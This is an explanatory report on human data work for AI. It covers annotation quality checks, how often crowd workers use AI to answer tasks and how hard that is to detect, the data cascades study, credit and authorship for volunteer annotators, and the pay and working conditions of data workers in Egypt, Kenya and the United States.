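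Reviewers left 68.4 percent of turns unchanged, made minor edits to 30.6 percent and reported major issues in 1 percent. Minor edits were supposed to fix only typing errors and punctuation, but the average edit changed about one character in six, which is more than such fixes usually need. The paper's examples also show reviewers making larger changes. In one, a Yemeni translation addressed a group, and the reviewer changed the verbs to the forms for speaking to one woman.

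Another published example suggests that review could also make a translation worse. A Saudi translator had written about water dripping behind a washing machine. The reviewer replaced the Gulf word for water with one more common elsewhere in the country. The rule forbade this change if the translator spoke Gulf Arabic. The reviewer also replaced the word for "washing machine" with one that usually means a sink.

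To measure consistency, the team had pairs of reviewers judge the same 50 to 110 turns. They gave the same verdict 68.2 percent of the time. If the shared turns were typical, someone who accepted everything unread would have matched a real reviewer about as often. El Mekki and colleagues report an agreement of 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, which they preferred to Cohen's kappa because kappa can be very low when one verdict dominates. Kappa would have been about 0.27 if the three verdicts were as common in this sample as in the whole dataset. On either measure, whether a turn was edited depended a good deal on who reviewed it.

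Alexandria's main reward was co-authorship of the paper for anyone who translated and revised at least 3,000 sentences. The paper thanks the other participants by name. The threshold was attainable, since there were about 107,000 turns to translate and then review, and the average participant handled nearly 4,000. However, it rewarded quantity, much as Aya's points had.

### What these checks add to an approval vote

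An approval vote takes seconds and would have removed obvious junk from either project, but it would not have shown why a reviewer disliked something. A thumbs down on the Yemeni turn could have meant bad spelling, the wrong dialect or the wrong gender, and a hurried reviewer might have approved it because the meaning was right. Community Alignment was meant to collect differing preferences, so a vote on whether an annotator had chosen the "right" answer would have worked against its purpose.

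| Check | What it catches best | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval vote | Obvious junk | Subtle faults and shared mistakes | Seconds per item |
| Attention test | Clicking without reading | Careful people with a wrong idea of the task, and AI | A few extra tasks |
| Graded reasons | Thoughtless choices | Plausible reasons written by AI | Writing time and trained auditors |
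| Review on six questions | Specific faults, which the reviewer can fix | Shared mistakes and bad corrections | A second speaker for every turn |

If each of Community Alignment's training tasks took ten minutes, which is only a guess, training a group of 500 cost between 23,000 and 75,000 dollars at the project's hourly rates. Alexandria had to find a second educated speaker from the same country for every translation, a requirement Aya could not have met in Zulu or Sindhi.

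Stricter checks also increase the risk of removing honest people. Community Alignment protected unpopular opinions by grading people's reasons instead of their choices, but an auditor may still give a low grade to "I just liked it", or to a good reason in clumsy English. Suppose auditors wrongly fail 5 percent of honest reasons and remove anyone who fails twice. An honest person with five graded reasons would have about a 2 percent chance of removal, compared with 26 percent for someone with 20. Limiting the share of failures instead of the number would be fairer to people who do a lot of work.

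Removing people for disagreeing with the majority is riskier still, because it removes real differences of opinion from the data and leaves unclear instructions uncorrected. He and colleagues treated disagreement as one warning sign, but at least looked at a person's labels before barring anyone. This safeguard was important because their crowd was often wrong, and someone who disagreed with it may well have been right. When a few barred workers complained, the team justified its decision with the statistics that had singled them out.

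### How many people answer with AI

The best-known estimate dates from around June 1, 2023, and is now out of date. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed. It classed 21 of 46 new summaries as AI-written, or 15 when they required near certainty, which gives the often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from 20 to 61 percent. They had also chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

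*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the test some weeks later on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. The newest measurements are in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, for which Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about privacy and drones on both platforms. They counted people as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere.

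| Date | Platform and task | People | Estimated share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 44 | 33–46% |
| Summer 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 161 | 33–35% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific, survey | 50 | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey | 49 | 83.7% |

The 2025 samples are small, but the gap between the platforms is far too wide to be chance. Organised fraud may explain some of it, since about 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses and none on Prolific did. The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 is not evidence that AI use fell there, because the task and the detection method had both changed.

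For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 44 had seen some that they believed AI had written. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to answer the survey.

All these figures may already be out of date. Xu and Malkin collected their data before browser agents, which can fill in a survey by themselves, were widely available. When they later tried agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people, but researchers can't count on every agent doing so.

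### Why detection is unreliable

Most survey answers are short, which makes AI-written text harder to detect. People can also edit a model's text, and some people write in the polished style that readers associate with AI. General-purpose detectors have performed poorly. In 2023 one of them, GPTZero, recognised only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own detector was right 99 percent of the time in tests, but only on the one task and chatbot they had trained it for.

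Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a person may paste an answer because she wrote it in another program. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes and other participants about six, though that difference could be due to chance. Asking people doesn't settle the matter either. Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including those Xu and Malkin suspected, even though participants were told that their answer would not affect their pay.

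Where few people use AI, even a good detector will be wrong about many of the answers it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of AI answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If 80 of 1,000 answers come from AI, as the Prolific figure suggests, it flags 72 of them along with 46 human ones, so 39 percent of the flagged answers are human-written. At the Mechanical Turk rate of AI use, that share would be only 1 percent.

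Researchers still penalise people on such evidence. Of the 44 surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. Community Alignment required annotators to write in English, so a Brazilian annotator who thought of a reason in Portuguese and translated it with software could easily have looked like someone who had used AI to come up with the reason.

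Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. *Prevalence and Prevention* reports a second experiment in which some workers were asked directly not to use AI and saw the text as an image, so that they could not copy it. Estimated use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 percent. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5 percent of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4 percent gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

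### What AI answers do to a record of human views

Xu and Malkin asked everyone whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using AI, 16 named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other 153 did. The others most often named someone from their own lives, such as a relative who had died. In the main survey, the unsuspected group was nearly three times as likely as the suspected group to want drone operators to delete their data. Counting all the answers together would have understated how much people care about deletion.

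Of the 46 suspected AI users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, compared with eight of the 153 others, so some of these differences may be between platforms rather than between people and AI. *Prevalence and Prevention* avoided this problem by using a single platform, and it also found that AI-written summaries resembled one another more than human ones did. But its detector worked by recognising what ChatGPT's summaries have in common, which probably exaggerated the resemblance.

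Meta's survey offers separate evidence, since it did not rely on catching annotators who used AI. If 21 models express a narrower range of values than people do, annotators who let a model choose for them will narrow the data in the same direction. That would have brought back the problem Community Alignment set out to solve, so its ban on AI-written reasons made sense even though it was hard to enforce.

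### The case for letting annotators use AI

The opposing argument is that people get tired, skip details and misremember words, and that AI can catch these mistakes. When an item has a right answer, it matters less whether a person found it without help.

*Prevalence and Prevention* provides some evidence for this. Summaries that its detector classed as AI-written kept 40.1 percent of the important terms from the original abstract, compared with 31.2 percent for human ones. Earlier research found that this measure closely tracks people's ratings of quality, though a summary can keep every important term and still get the finding wrong. Workers whom the researchers directly asked not to use AI kept fewer of the terms, perhaps because they also avoided copying phrases from the abstract.

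He et al. provide stronger evidence on accuracy, since combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's was more accurate than using either alone. But they collected the two sets of labels separately, so people and the model could make different mistakes. If 20 workers had all consulted GPT-4, their majority vote would have added little to GPT-4's own answer.

Xu and Malkin found evidence against the idea that AI users are more careful. Only 67.4 percent of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 90.9 percent of the others, although three leading chatbots answered it correctly. Those who failed may have used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest without reading. Again, the suspected AI users came mostly from Mechanical Turk and the others mostly from Prolific, so the result shows more about people rushing to finish than about conscientious annotators with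 a good tool.

Alexandria's translators are closer to the second group. The project initially aimed for purely manual translation, but later allowed AI help in technical subjects such as energy and logistics if the translator reworked the result by hand. Of 28 participants who answered a survey, 24 had used AI or a translation program, and nine had relied on it for more than 500 sentences. They mostly used these tools to look up technical terms or check what the English meant. Some had a program produce a draft in Modern Standard Arabic, which they then turned into dialect.

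This approach suits translation, where the meaning is fixed and the translator supplies what the program lacks. It could also have pulled the dialects towards formal Arabic. Translators noticed this tendency in technical conversations but attributed it to missing dialect words. The low rate of major issues suggests that the tools did no serious harm, but El Mekki and colleagues did not compare assisted translations with unassisted ones. Their spreadsheets already had a notes column for each turn, and adding a checkbox for AI help would have made that comparison possible.

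## Credit for data work: the data cascades study and authorship for annotators

Careful checking takes time that researchers and engineers could spend on building models. In 2020 a team at Google Research asked AI developers how they handled their data. The developers said that models brought prestige, while work on data mostly went unnoticed. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) describe the consequences in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*.

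### Fifty-three interviews

The team interviewed the 53 participants by video between May and July 2020, for about 75 minutes each. They included engineers, startup founders and professors, and all of them applied AI where mistakes can hurt people, for example in detecting cancer, approving loans or spotting landslides. Twenty-three worked in or on India, 16 on the United States and 14 on East and West African countries, mostly Nigeria.

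Sambasivan and colleagues define a data cascade as a series of compounding events in which a fault in the data causes harm later. For instance, some developers trained models on spotless images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in real use when images had specks of dust on them. The fault usually enters while a team is collecting or labelling data, but it may not show until people are using the model, in some cases two or three years later.

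Of the participants, 92 percent (49 people) had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more. Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades into four kinds. The table shows their percentages as numbers of people, some of whom appear in more than one row.

| Kind of cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
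| The physical world was messier than the training data | 29 | 13 | 6 | 10 |
| Developers knew too little about the subject | 23 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Developers and data collectors had conflicting rewards | 17 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Organisations documented data poorly for one another | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Conflicting rewards came up much more often in the African interviews than in the American ones. The most likely reason is that American developers could often start from existing data, such as satellite images, while most of the others had to ask nurses, farmers or wildlife patrols to collect new data.

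### A model that predicted poaching

One participant's team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The cascade unfolded like this:

1. The team trained the model on data that left out most poaching attacks.
2. The model learned where the recorded attacks had happened, which was a poor guide to where poachers went.
3. The team put the model into use, and patrollers told them that the predicted places were wrong.
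4. The team worked with the patrollers and only then discovered how much was missing.
5. The patrollers were already overstretched, so following the predictions risked concentrating them in a few areas and leaving others to the poachers.

Ordinary testing can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose poachers strike 60 times a year deep in a forest and 20 times near a ranger station. Patrollers discover 10 percent of the attacks deep in the forest and 60 percent of those near the station, so they record six in the forest and 12 near the station. A model trained on half of these records will recommend patrols near the station, and it will appear correct when tested on the other half. The extra patrols will find more of the attacks near the station, making the next year's records even more lopsided.

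Sambasivan and colleagues do not explain why the attacks were missing from the real data, and they describe the misdirected patrols as a risk, not as something that happened. They attribute the case to developers' lack of subject knowledge. Developers often decided what to collect, correct or discard in fields they did not know, and consulted experts only when a model went wrong. The patrollers could probably have pointed out the missing attacks before anyone trained a model.

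### Why data work earned so little

Work on models led to publications and citations, which helped people get jobs and research placements. Improvements to a dataset were hard to track, so managers rarely rewarded them. The paper's title comes from a remark by a healthcare developer in India. Clients expected "magic" from AI and were reluctant to pay for good data. Universities taught with small, clean practice datasets, although 74 percent of the participants had to collect data from scratch in their jobs.

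The people who collected the data had even less reason to take care. Nurses, patrollers and farmers often did it on top of their normal work, without adequate extra pay. One startup founder recalled a community health worker who had once collected good data but lost motivation because the salary stayed at 3,000 rupees a month however good the data was. In an American wildlife project, data collectors forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes, and the data was useless for the model. In a few projects, field workers invented data. Their managers sometimes got joint publications or media attention from the partnership, but the field workers did not.

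The table's third row counts only cascades that arose from this mismatch between developers and their partners. The study gives no percentage for developers who neglected data for the sake of their careers.

Good habits could prevent a lot of damage with little effort. A team studying marine life in a remote Nordic environment took field notes so thorough that they included the time of a lunch break. That note later helped the team diagnose a fault and save a large part of a dataset that would have been very hard to collect again.

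### What the interviews can support

Interviews like these are a good way to learn how a fault travels from a camera or a clinic to a model, because the people involved can explain each step, but they cannot show how common cascades are in AI generally. The team recruited participants through professional networks and developer communities, so the 92 percent describes only these 53 people. The definition of a cascade is also broad enough to include wasted effort and repeated work as well as harm to patients, so few projects of any kind would avoid one.

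The evidence about incentives is weaker than the evidence about faults. Sambasivan and colleagues did not compare their teams with teams that rewarded data work well, so they could not show that better rewards prevent cascades. They also interviewed developers, not field workers, so they heard the health worker's reasons, for example, through the founder. They recommend that employers count data collection and documentation towards promotion, and that developers share publications with field partners. Both proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them.

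### Whether data work has gained standing

Researchers can now publish datasets more easily at a prestigious venue. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, and submissions reached 1,995 in 2025. That year, 84 percent of the accepted papers introduced new data as part of a benchmark or other evaluation, so the track has mainly raised the standing of people who build evaluations.

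Old attitudes have not disappeared. A quarter of the 851 authors who answered a survey about the 2025 track thought reviewing needed to improve, and some complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical value. Of the 155 reviewers who answered, 11 percent had judged papers without opening the datasets. For 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and warned that a large collection of data is not enough. Authors must explain what problem the data addresses and what claims it can support. That is a reasonable scientific standard, but it rewards the design of a dataset more than the labour of filling it.

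Papers often leave out basic information about their annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025. They used a language model to extract the details, after checking that it agreed with the labels they had settled on about as well as people agreed with one another. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4 percent of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7 percent and language proficiency for 24 percent. They often left out pay as well.

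Reporting improved steadily until 2021. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about these details, and progress then slowed. A shift towards quick model evaluations, which researchers document less well, does not explain the slowdown, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting levelled off for new datasets too. The checklist may have formalised habits that careful authors already had. Papers may also omit details because their authors did not think them worth mentioning or reviewers did not insist, so a gap does not prove that annotators went untrained or unpaid.

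Other evidence is mixed. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that dataset papers at several conferences increasingly described their guidelines and quality checks between 2022 and 2024, although CVPR, a major computer vision conference, lagged behind. *Data-Centric AI in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) still said that researchers paid disproportionately little attention to data, but it is a position paper and offers this as an observation.

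Responsibility for data quality also remains scattered inside companies. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them in self-driving cars and similar fields. Individual teams looked after a data source, a model or a check, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. One engineer could not check every road marking in his team's data by hand, so the team trained a model on the labels and re-examined the sequences where it made unusually large errors. This finds many mistakes without a full manual check, but the model can learn errors in the labels and then fail to flag them.

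None of these sources tracks promotions, job offers or salaries. They show that researchers who lead dataset projects have better places to publish than they did in 2020, but they offer little evidence that the people who label the data have gained much.

### Names in print

For unpaid contributors, professional credit depends largely on where their names appear. Aya printed the names of its most active volunteers. World Wide Dishes, a dataset about food, listed its contributors in an appendix and gave its community ambassadors a section of their own. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) named only people who had given permission, and some had refused.

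A list of names does not show who did what, so *NusaCrowd* (2022), a project that brings together datasets in Indonesian languages, awarded points for contributions and updated a public table every week. The project planned to publish the final table with the research paper, and it left ownership of each dataset with whoever had made it.

Acknowledgements can list thousands of people, but universities and employers mostly give credit for authorship. Masakhane, a grassroots community that works on African languages, used authorship to open research to people who would normally have been only annotators. Singh and colleagues cite its 2020 translation project, which covered 30 African languages, as a forerunner of Aya. The first author listed on the project's paper is "∀", the mathematical symbol for "for all", which stands for the whole community. The names of contributors follow, including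 some with no formal training in the field.

### Authorship at Global PIQA

*Global PIQA* (2025) used authorship on a much larger scale. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries made this test of everyday common sense, which covers 141 language varieties. Each item in its main part has a prompt and two solutions, one of which is wrong. Contributors wrote these items directly in their own languages, often about local food, customs or household objects. The organisers asked for at least 100 items per dataset and offered co-authorship to everyone whose dataset they included.

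The organisers preferred this to paying outside annotators, who they thought had little incentive to write good examples. Researchers know the subject, and their names are on the result. Many contributors took unusual care. One group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends, and another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded natural. Of the 146 groups, 128 drafted everything without a language model. Sixteen had a model write first drafts, and the two that reported figures kept only 14.6 and 22 percent of them.

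A later check gives some idea of the quality. When the authors rechecked the items to correct the English translations, they also changed 7.3 percent of the items in the original languages. That is a low rate for open-ended writing, although the authors were mostly rechecking their own work. The project did not compare its items with any written by paid writers, so its results don't show that authorship was a better incentive than pay. Community Alignment, which paid well and checked people's reasons, also got careful work from most of its annotators.

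Projects also require very different amounts of work for authorship. For Alexandria, El Mekki and colleagues agreed in advance with the translators on a threshold of 3,000 sentences. A Global PIQA dataset needed 100 items, which a group could share. Writing an item is harder than translating a sentence, but probably not 30 times harder.

A place on a paper is also worth much more to a doctoral student than to the grandmother who listened to the items. When hundreds of people share a paper, the first author gets most of the credit. Some researchers told Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (*Building Better*, 2024) that more prominent colleagues had taken first authorship on papers despite contributing little or nothing to them.

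### Paying people and letting them change the task

A third approach is to pay contributors and give them a say. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 79 people from 35 countries, many of them journalists or activists, helped annotate news reports about violence against women. The organisers wanted to identify harmful habits in reporting, such as blaming the victim, and to find out whether software could help journalists avoid them.

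The organisers brought a draft list of categories to a first online workshop in December 2024 and invited people to criticise it, whereas annotators normally receive a finished list. Spanish speakers asked for a category for passive sentences that play down the killer's role. Others noticed that photographs could be as harmful as the text, so the organisers added images to the task.

The participants also exposed a problem with having one list for everybody. The English draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this came across as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. People also disagreed about whether reports should give the exact location of a crime. The organisers therefore held separate Spanish and English workshops in 2025. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, could agree on a working list. The English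 speakers, from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder.

The first workshop was unpaid. At the later ones, participants received 60 US dollars for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour session, and those who led discussions received 100. Afterwards, 18 Spanish speakers and ten English speakers annotated between one and 60 articles each online. Each received 40 dollars, plus another 50 to 150 if they annotated at least five articles. Someone who annotated one article earned 40 dollars, while someone who annotated 60 earned at most 190, or about three dollars per article. The organisers chose this structure because they did not want to reward volume alone.

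Participants had no say over these amounts. Gao and colleagues considered consulting them but feared burdening them with a question that budgets and university rules had largely settled. They did not announce the rates for the online work at the start, and some payments arrived late because their universities had no good system for paying people abroad. Feedback was mostly positive, though they acknowledge that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

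The projects gave contributors different mixtures of reward and influence:

| Project | Main reward | How people earned it | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | Printed name, certificate, clothing | Points | What to write, and to some extent which languages to include |
| Alexandria | Co-authorship | 3,000 sentences | How to translate, and which conversations to reject |
| Global PIQA | Co-authorship | A dataset the organisers included | Topics and working methods |
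| Annotation workshops | Money and an acknowledgement by name | Attendance and number of articles | Categories and articles, but not pay |

### The dispute over free work for companies

Credit becomes more contentious when a company stands to gain. Between June and October 2024, Ousidhoum and colleagues surveyed 81 people who worked on languages with limited data. More than 67 percent had been denied proper credit, such as pay or authorship, at least once. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Organisers told junior researchers that joining a language community was prestigious and would look good on a CV, and told others that helping speakers of their language was reward enough.

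The survey probably overstates how common this is, since people with a grievance had more reason to answer, and its authors acknowledge the risk of selection bias. Respondents also answered about their whole careers and judged for themselves what credit they deserved. The authors withheld the names of the projects, so the complaint about merchandise cannot be linked to Aya or any other project. Still, even a few such cases give organisers reason to take care.

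The critics' best argument is that volunteers have little bargaining power. In the survey, 60 percent of respondents wanted to build technology for their own languages, and some seemed to feel a duty to do so. Someone who fears that their language will disappear from computers can hardly threaten to withhold their work, so a company can get it for much less than it is worth. Once the data is public, the volunteer also has no say in how the company uses it. Critics call it "participation-washing" when organisers invite people to take part without giving them real power.

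Defenders answer that the volunteers are building a public resource, which does not belong to the company that runs the website. Anyone can use Aya's pairs, including universities, the company's competitors and the volunteers themselves, whereas a company that pays for data can keep it private. Singh and colleagues place Aya alongside BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers around the world that produced the language model BLOOM.

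The answer is persuasive about access but less so about who profits. A company with engineers and computing power can do far more with an open dataset than a teacher in Madagascar. Openness also may not extend to the models. Aya's pairs are licensed for commercial use, but Cohere For AI released the later Aya Expanse models for non-commercial use only. A volunteer who wanted to build a business on one of those models would need Cohere's permission.

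Defenders also argue that many languages would get no human-annotated data without volunteers. Commercial platforms often have few or no speakers of a small language, and companies see little profit in finding them. A volunteer campaign can reach those speakers through friends, teachers and student clubs. If organisers had to pay everyone by the hour, some campaigns would never start, and their languages would depend on machine translation or be left out.

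This is a good defence of projects that have no money, but a weaker one for companies that do. Meta paid local organisations to record speech in hundreds of languages for Omnilingual ASR, so it is possible to pay for data and still reach small languages. At the rough estimate given earlier, paying for all of Aya's released pairs would have cost about half a million Canadian dollars, a modest sum for a company that develops language models.

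Payment can attract people who care only about finishing quickly, and sending it across borders is slow, as the workshop organisers discovered. Participants there also wanted training, mentoring and public recognition, which money does not replace. However, relying on goodwill limits participation to people who can afford to work for nothing. Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators under binding contracts, settling authorship before work starts, and telling annotators how they could become co-authors, for example by analysing a model's errors in their language. A project that does all this can still release its data openly.

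Organisers can also keep some control over data they publish. *Global PIQA* allows companies to test models on it but forbids them to train on it. This rule is hard to enforce and hard to reconcile with the dataset's Creative Commons licence, which normally lets people reuse material for any purpose if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms.

### Te Hiku Media's terms

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, went further. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud so it could build speech recognition for their language. The task was much like Common Voice's, but the terms were very different. About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours in ten days, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022.

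Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. It regards itself as the caretaker of the recordings rather than the owner. Anyone who wants to use them must ask permission, respect Māori values, stay within what the speakers consented to and pass any benefits back to Māori. Te Hiku used the data to build its own speech tools and turned away companies that wanted the recordings.

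This answers the critics' main complaint, because the community can refuse a use it dislikes and bargain over one it accepts. It also shows that people will volunteer in large numbers without an open licence, at least for an organisation they trust.

Supporters of open data can fairly reply that Te Hiku had its own engineers. A community without them could restrict access to its recordings and end up with no useful technology and no control over any. Outside researchers also cannot freely check or improve data they have to request, and somebody has to decide who speaks for the community when its members disagree. Mozilla Data Collective may make the lack of engineers less of a problem, since communities that use it don't have to build their own platform.

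A licence also binds only those who get the recordings from Te Hiku. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on more than 1,000 hours of Māori audio from the web. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission, but their licence did not cover audio OpenAI had collected elsewhere.

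## Paid data workers: pay, contracts and organising

Data workers are paid for work that volunteers do for credit, and they rarely work directly for the company whose model they help to train. For example, an Egyptian who labels data for Microsoft may use a platform that Microsoft runs but sign up through a vendor such as Clickworker, which handles her registration and pay. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025) quotes one worker whose pay stays with Clickworker for 39 days before it goes to PayPal, where it remains until the start of the next month.

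Google pays GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to supply people who evaluate its AI. GlobalLogic employs some of these raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the American union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. People who rate the same Google model can therefore have different employers, and some may get paid holidays while others don't.

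Vendors organise the work in two main ways. Some are outsourcing firms, such as San Francisco-based Sama, which employs people in an office in Nairobi, where managers supervise them. Others are platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, which hires independent contractors, pays them by the task and relies heavily on software to manage them. The Dutch research group SOMO counted at least 30 vendors of both kinds that work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, 2026).

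Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri popularised the name "ghost work" for this kind of labour in a 2019 book. Ford Foundation's *Third-party Services and Supply Chain* (2023) lists content moderators, hotline coordinators and data annotators among the ghost workers, and says they are usually underpaid and lack benefits such as health insurance. Some people who sympathise with the term's aim criticise it. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, warn that constantly calling these workers invisible, or an underclass, can undermine their campaign for recognition as skilled professionals. Developers' low regard for data work already makes that campaign harder.

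### Three surveys and whom they reached

Nobody has a list of all data workers to sample at random, so the results of any survey depend on how the researchers found respondents.

Raymond and colleagues posted a 133-question survey as a task on two platforms, Microworkers and Clickworker, between May and September 2024, and 639 people in Egypt completed it. The team also held ten small focus groups with workers recruited through social media. Posting a survey as a task is a good way to reach ordinary users of a platform, including those without a grievance, but it misses people who have stopped using the platform and favours those who look for work often.

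Pidoux and colleagues ran a survey with the African Content Moderators Union. Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and companies also use their decisions to train AI. Five of the paper's eight authors belong to the union. They helped write the questions, adjusted the wage brackets to local salaries and sent the survey to their contacts. Of the 81 people who answered, 78 were current or former moderators and three had only labelled data. Eighteen of the moderators also labelled data. Only 14 of the 81 still had a job. Nearly all those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama.

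The survey therefore mostly describes former Sama moderators who were in touch with a union. It can't be used to estimate a typical wage for African data workers, and Pidoux and colleagues call it exploratory. The paper also maps 17 firms with operations in 43 of Africa's 55 countries. The map is more useful for finding companies than for counting workers, because the underlying data wrongly lists one outsourcing firm as having more than three million employees.

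TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The union tested the survey on its own members, then spread it through social media and worker networks. Angry or organised workers were probably more likely to see and answer it. This matters a lot for the percentages, but less for workers' descriptions of how a timer or a suspension works.

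| | Egypt | Mostly Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 639 | 81 | 160 |
| How researchers found them | Tasks on two platforms | A union's contacts | Social media and worker networks |
| Typical arrangement | Small tasks on a platform | Office job at an outsourcing firm | Remote work for a vendor |
| Pay | $1.22 an hour on average | Most often $251–500 a month | Median of $15 an hour |
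| Working time | 12.3 hours a week on average | Over 8 hours a day for 61% | Median of 29 paid hours a week |

### What the work pays

The Egyptian workers earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms for 12 hours of work a week, or $1.22 an hour. Someone who earns the minimum wage of about $147 a month for 40 to 48 hours a week gets less, between 71 and 85 cents an hour. Raymond and colleagues compare the two monthly figures, which is misleading because one is for part-time work and the other is for a full-time job.

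The bigger problem in Egypt is that work is scarce and unpredictable. Nearly half of the respondents had made less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4 percent had made more than $300. Three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills. Workers also had difficulty getting hold of their money, and 120 people had used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates to transfer it.

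Raymond and colleagues also write that hourly rates have been frozen since 2018. The older figure they cite, $4.43 an hour, is more than three times the Egyptian one, but it comes from a survey of many countries, so it can't show whether pay in Egypt has risen or fallen.

In the mostly Kenyan survey, 34 of the 58 people who answered the question about pay earned between $251 and $500 a month. At eight hours a day for 22 days a month, that is $1.43 to $2.84 an hour. Pidoux and colleagues report that 42 people, or 72.4 percent, earned $500 or less, but this leaves out the five who earned under $100, so the correct figure is 47 people, or 81 percent. Kenya's average monthly earnings are about $590.

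American data workers earn far more per hour, but their living costs are much higher. A worker with the median wage and hours earns $22,620 a year. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 22 percent had at some point been homeless because they could not afford housing. Only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer.

Some clients pay different prices for the same task in different countries. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that bought photos and videos of people's identity documents, paying people $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil and $7 in India, Mexico and the Philippines. Lower pay for the same labour may reflect lower local living costs, but the risk from a leaked passport photo is much the same in India as in the United States.

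### Unpaid time and sudden endings

An hourly wage overstates what people earn if they also spend unpaid hours at the computer. In the American survey, 66 percent spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent received pay when no tasks were available. Someone who gets $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

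Among the American respondents, 26 percent were not paid for training and 53 percent were not paid for taking qualification tests. Among independent contractors, 56 percent were not paid for training. A worker can pass a qualification test and then find no work available. Of the 22 people who had calculated their real hourly pay, about 16 believed it had sometimes fallen below the minimum wage.

The other two surveys have less data on unpaid time. Raymond and colleagues give no figures for training, though half of the women and 38 percent of the men checked for new tasks more than once a day. In the mostly Kenyan survey, 27 of 61 people had contracts for more than eight hours a day, while 38 of 62 worked that long. The results do not show whether employers paid for the extra time.

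Work can also stop without warning. About a third of the American respondents had been suspended, nearly always without pay. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an alleged rule breach and received what looked like an automated reply from support. A favourite manager, to whom the worker had sent a farewell message, eventually got the account restored. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason. Platforms have to remove cheats, but honest workers need to know what they are accused of and have someone to appeal to.

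Outsourcing firms provide a job and a monthly wage, but often only for a short time. Of 63 people in the mostly Kenyan survey, 15 had contracts of less than three months, 14 of them at Sama, and seven had no contract. Short or missing contracts seem to be common elsewhere too. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes both across South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

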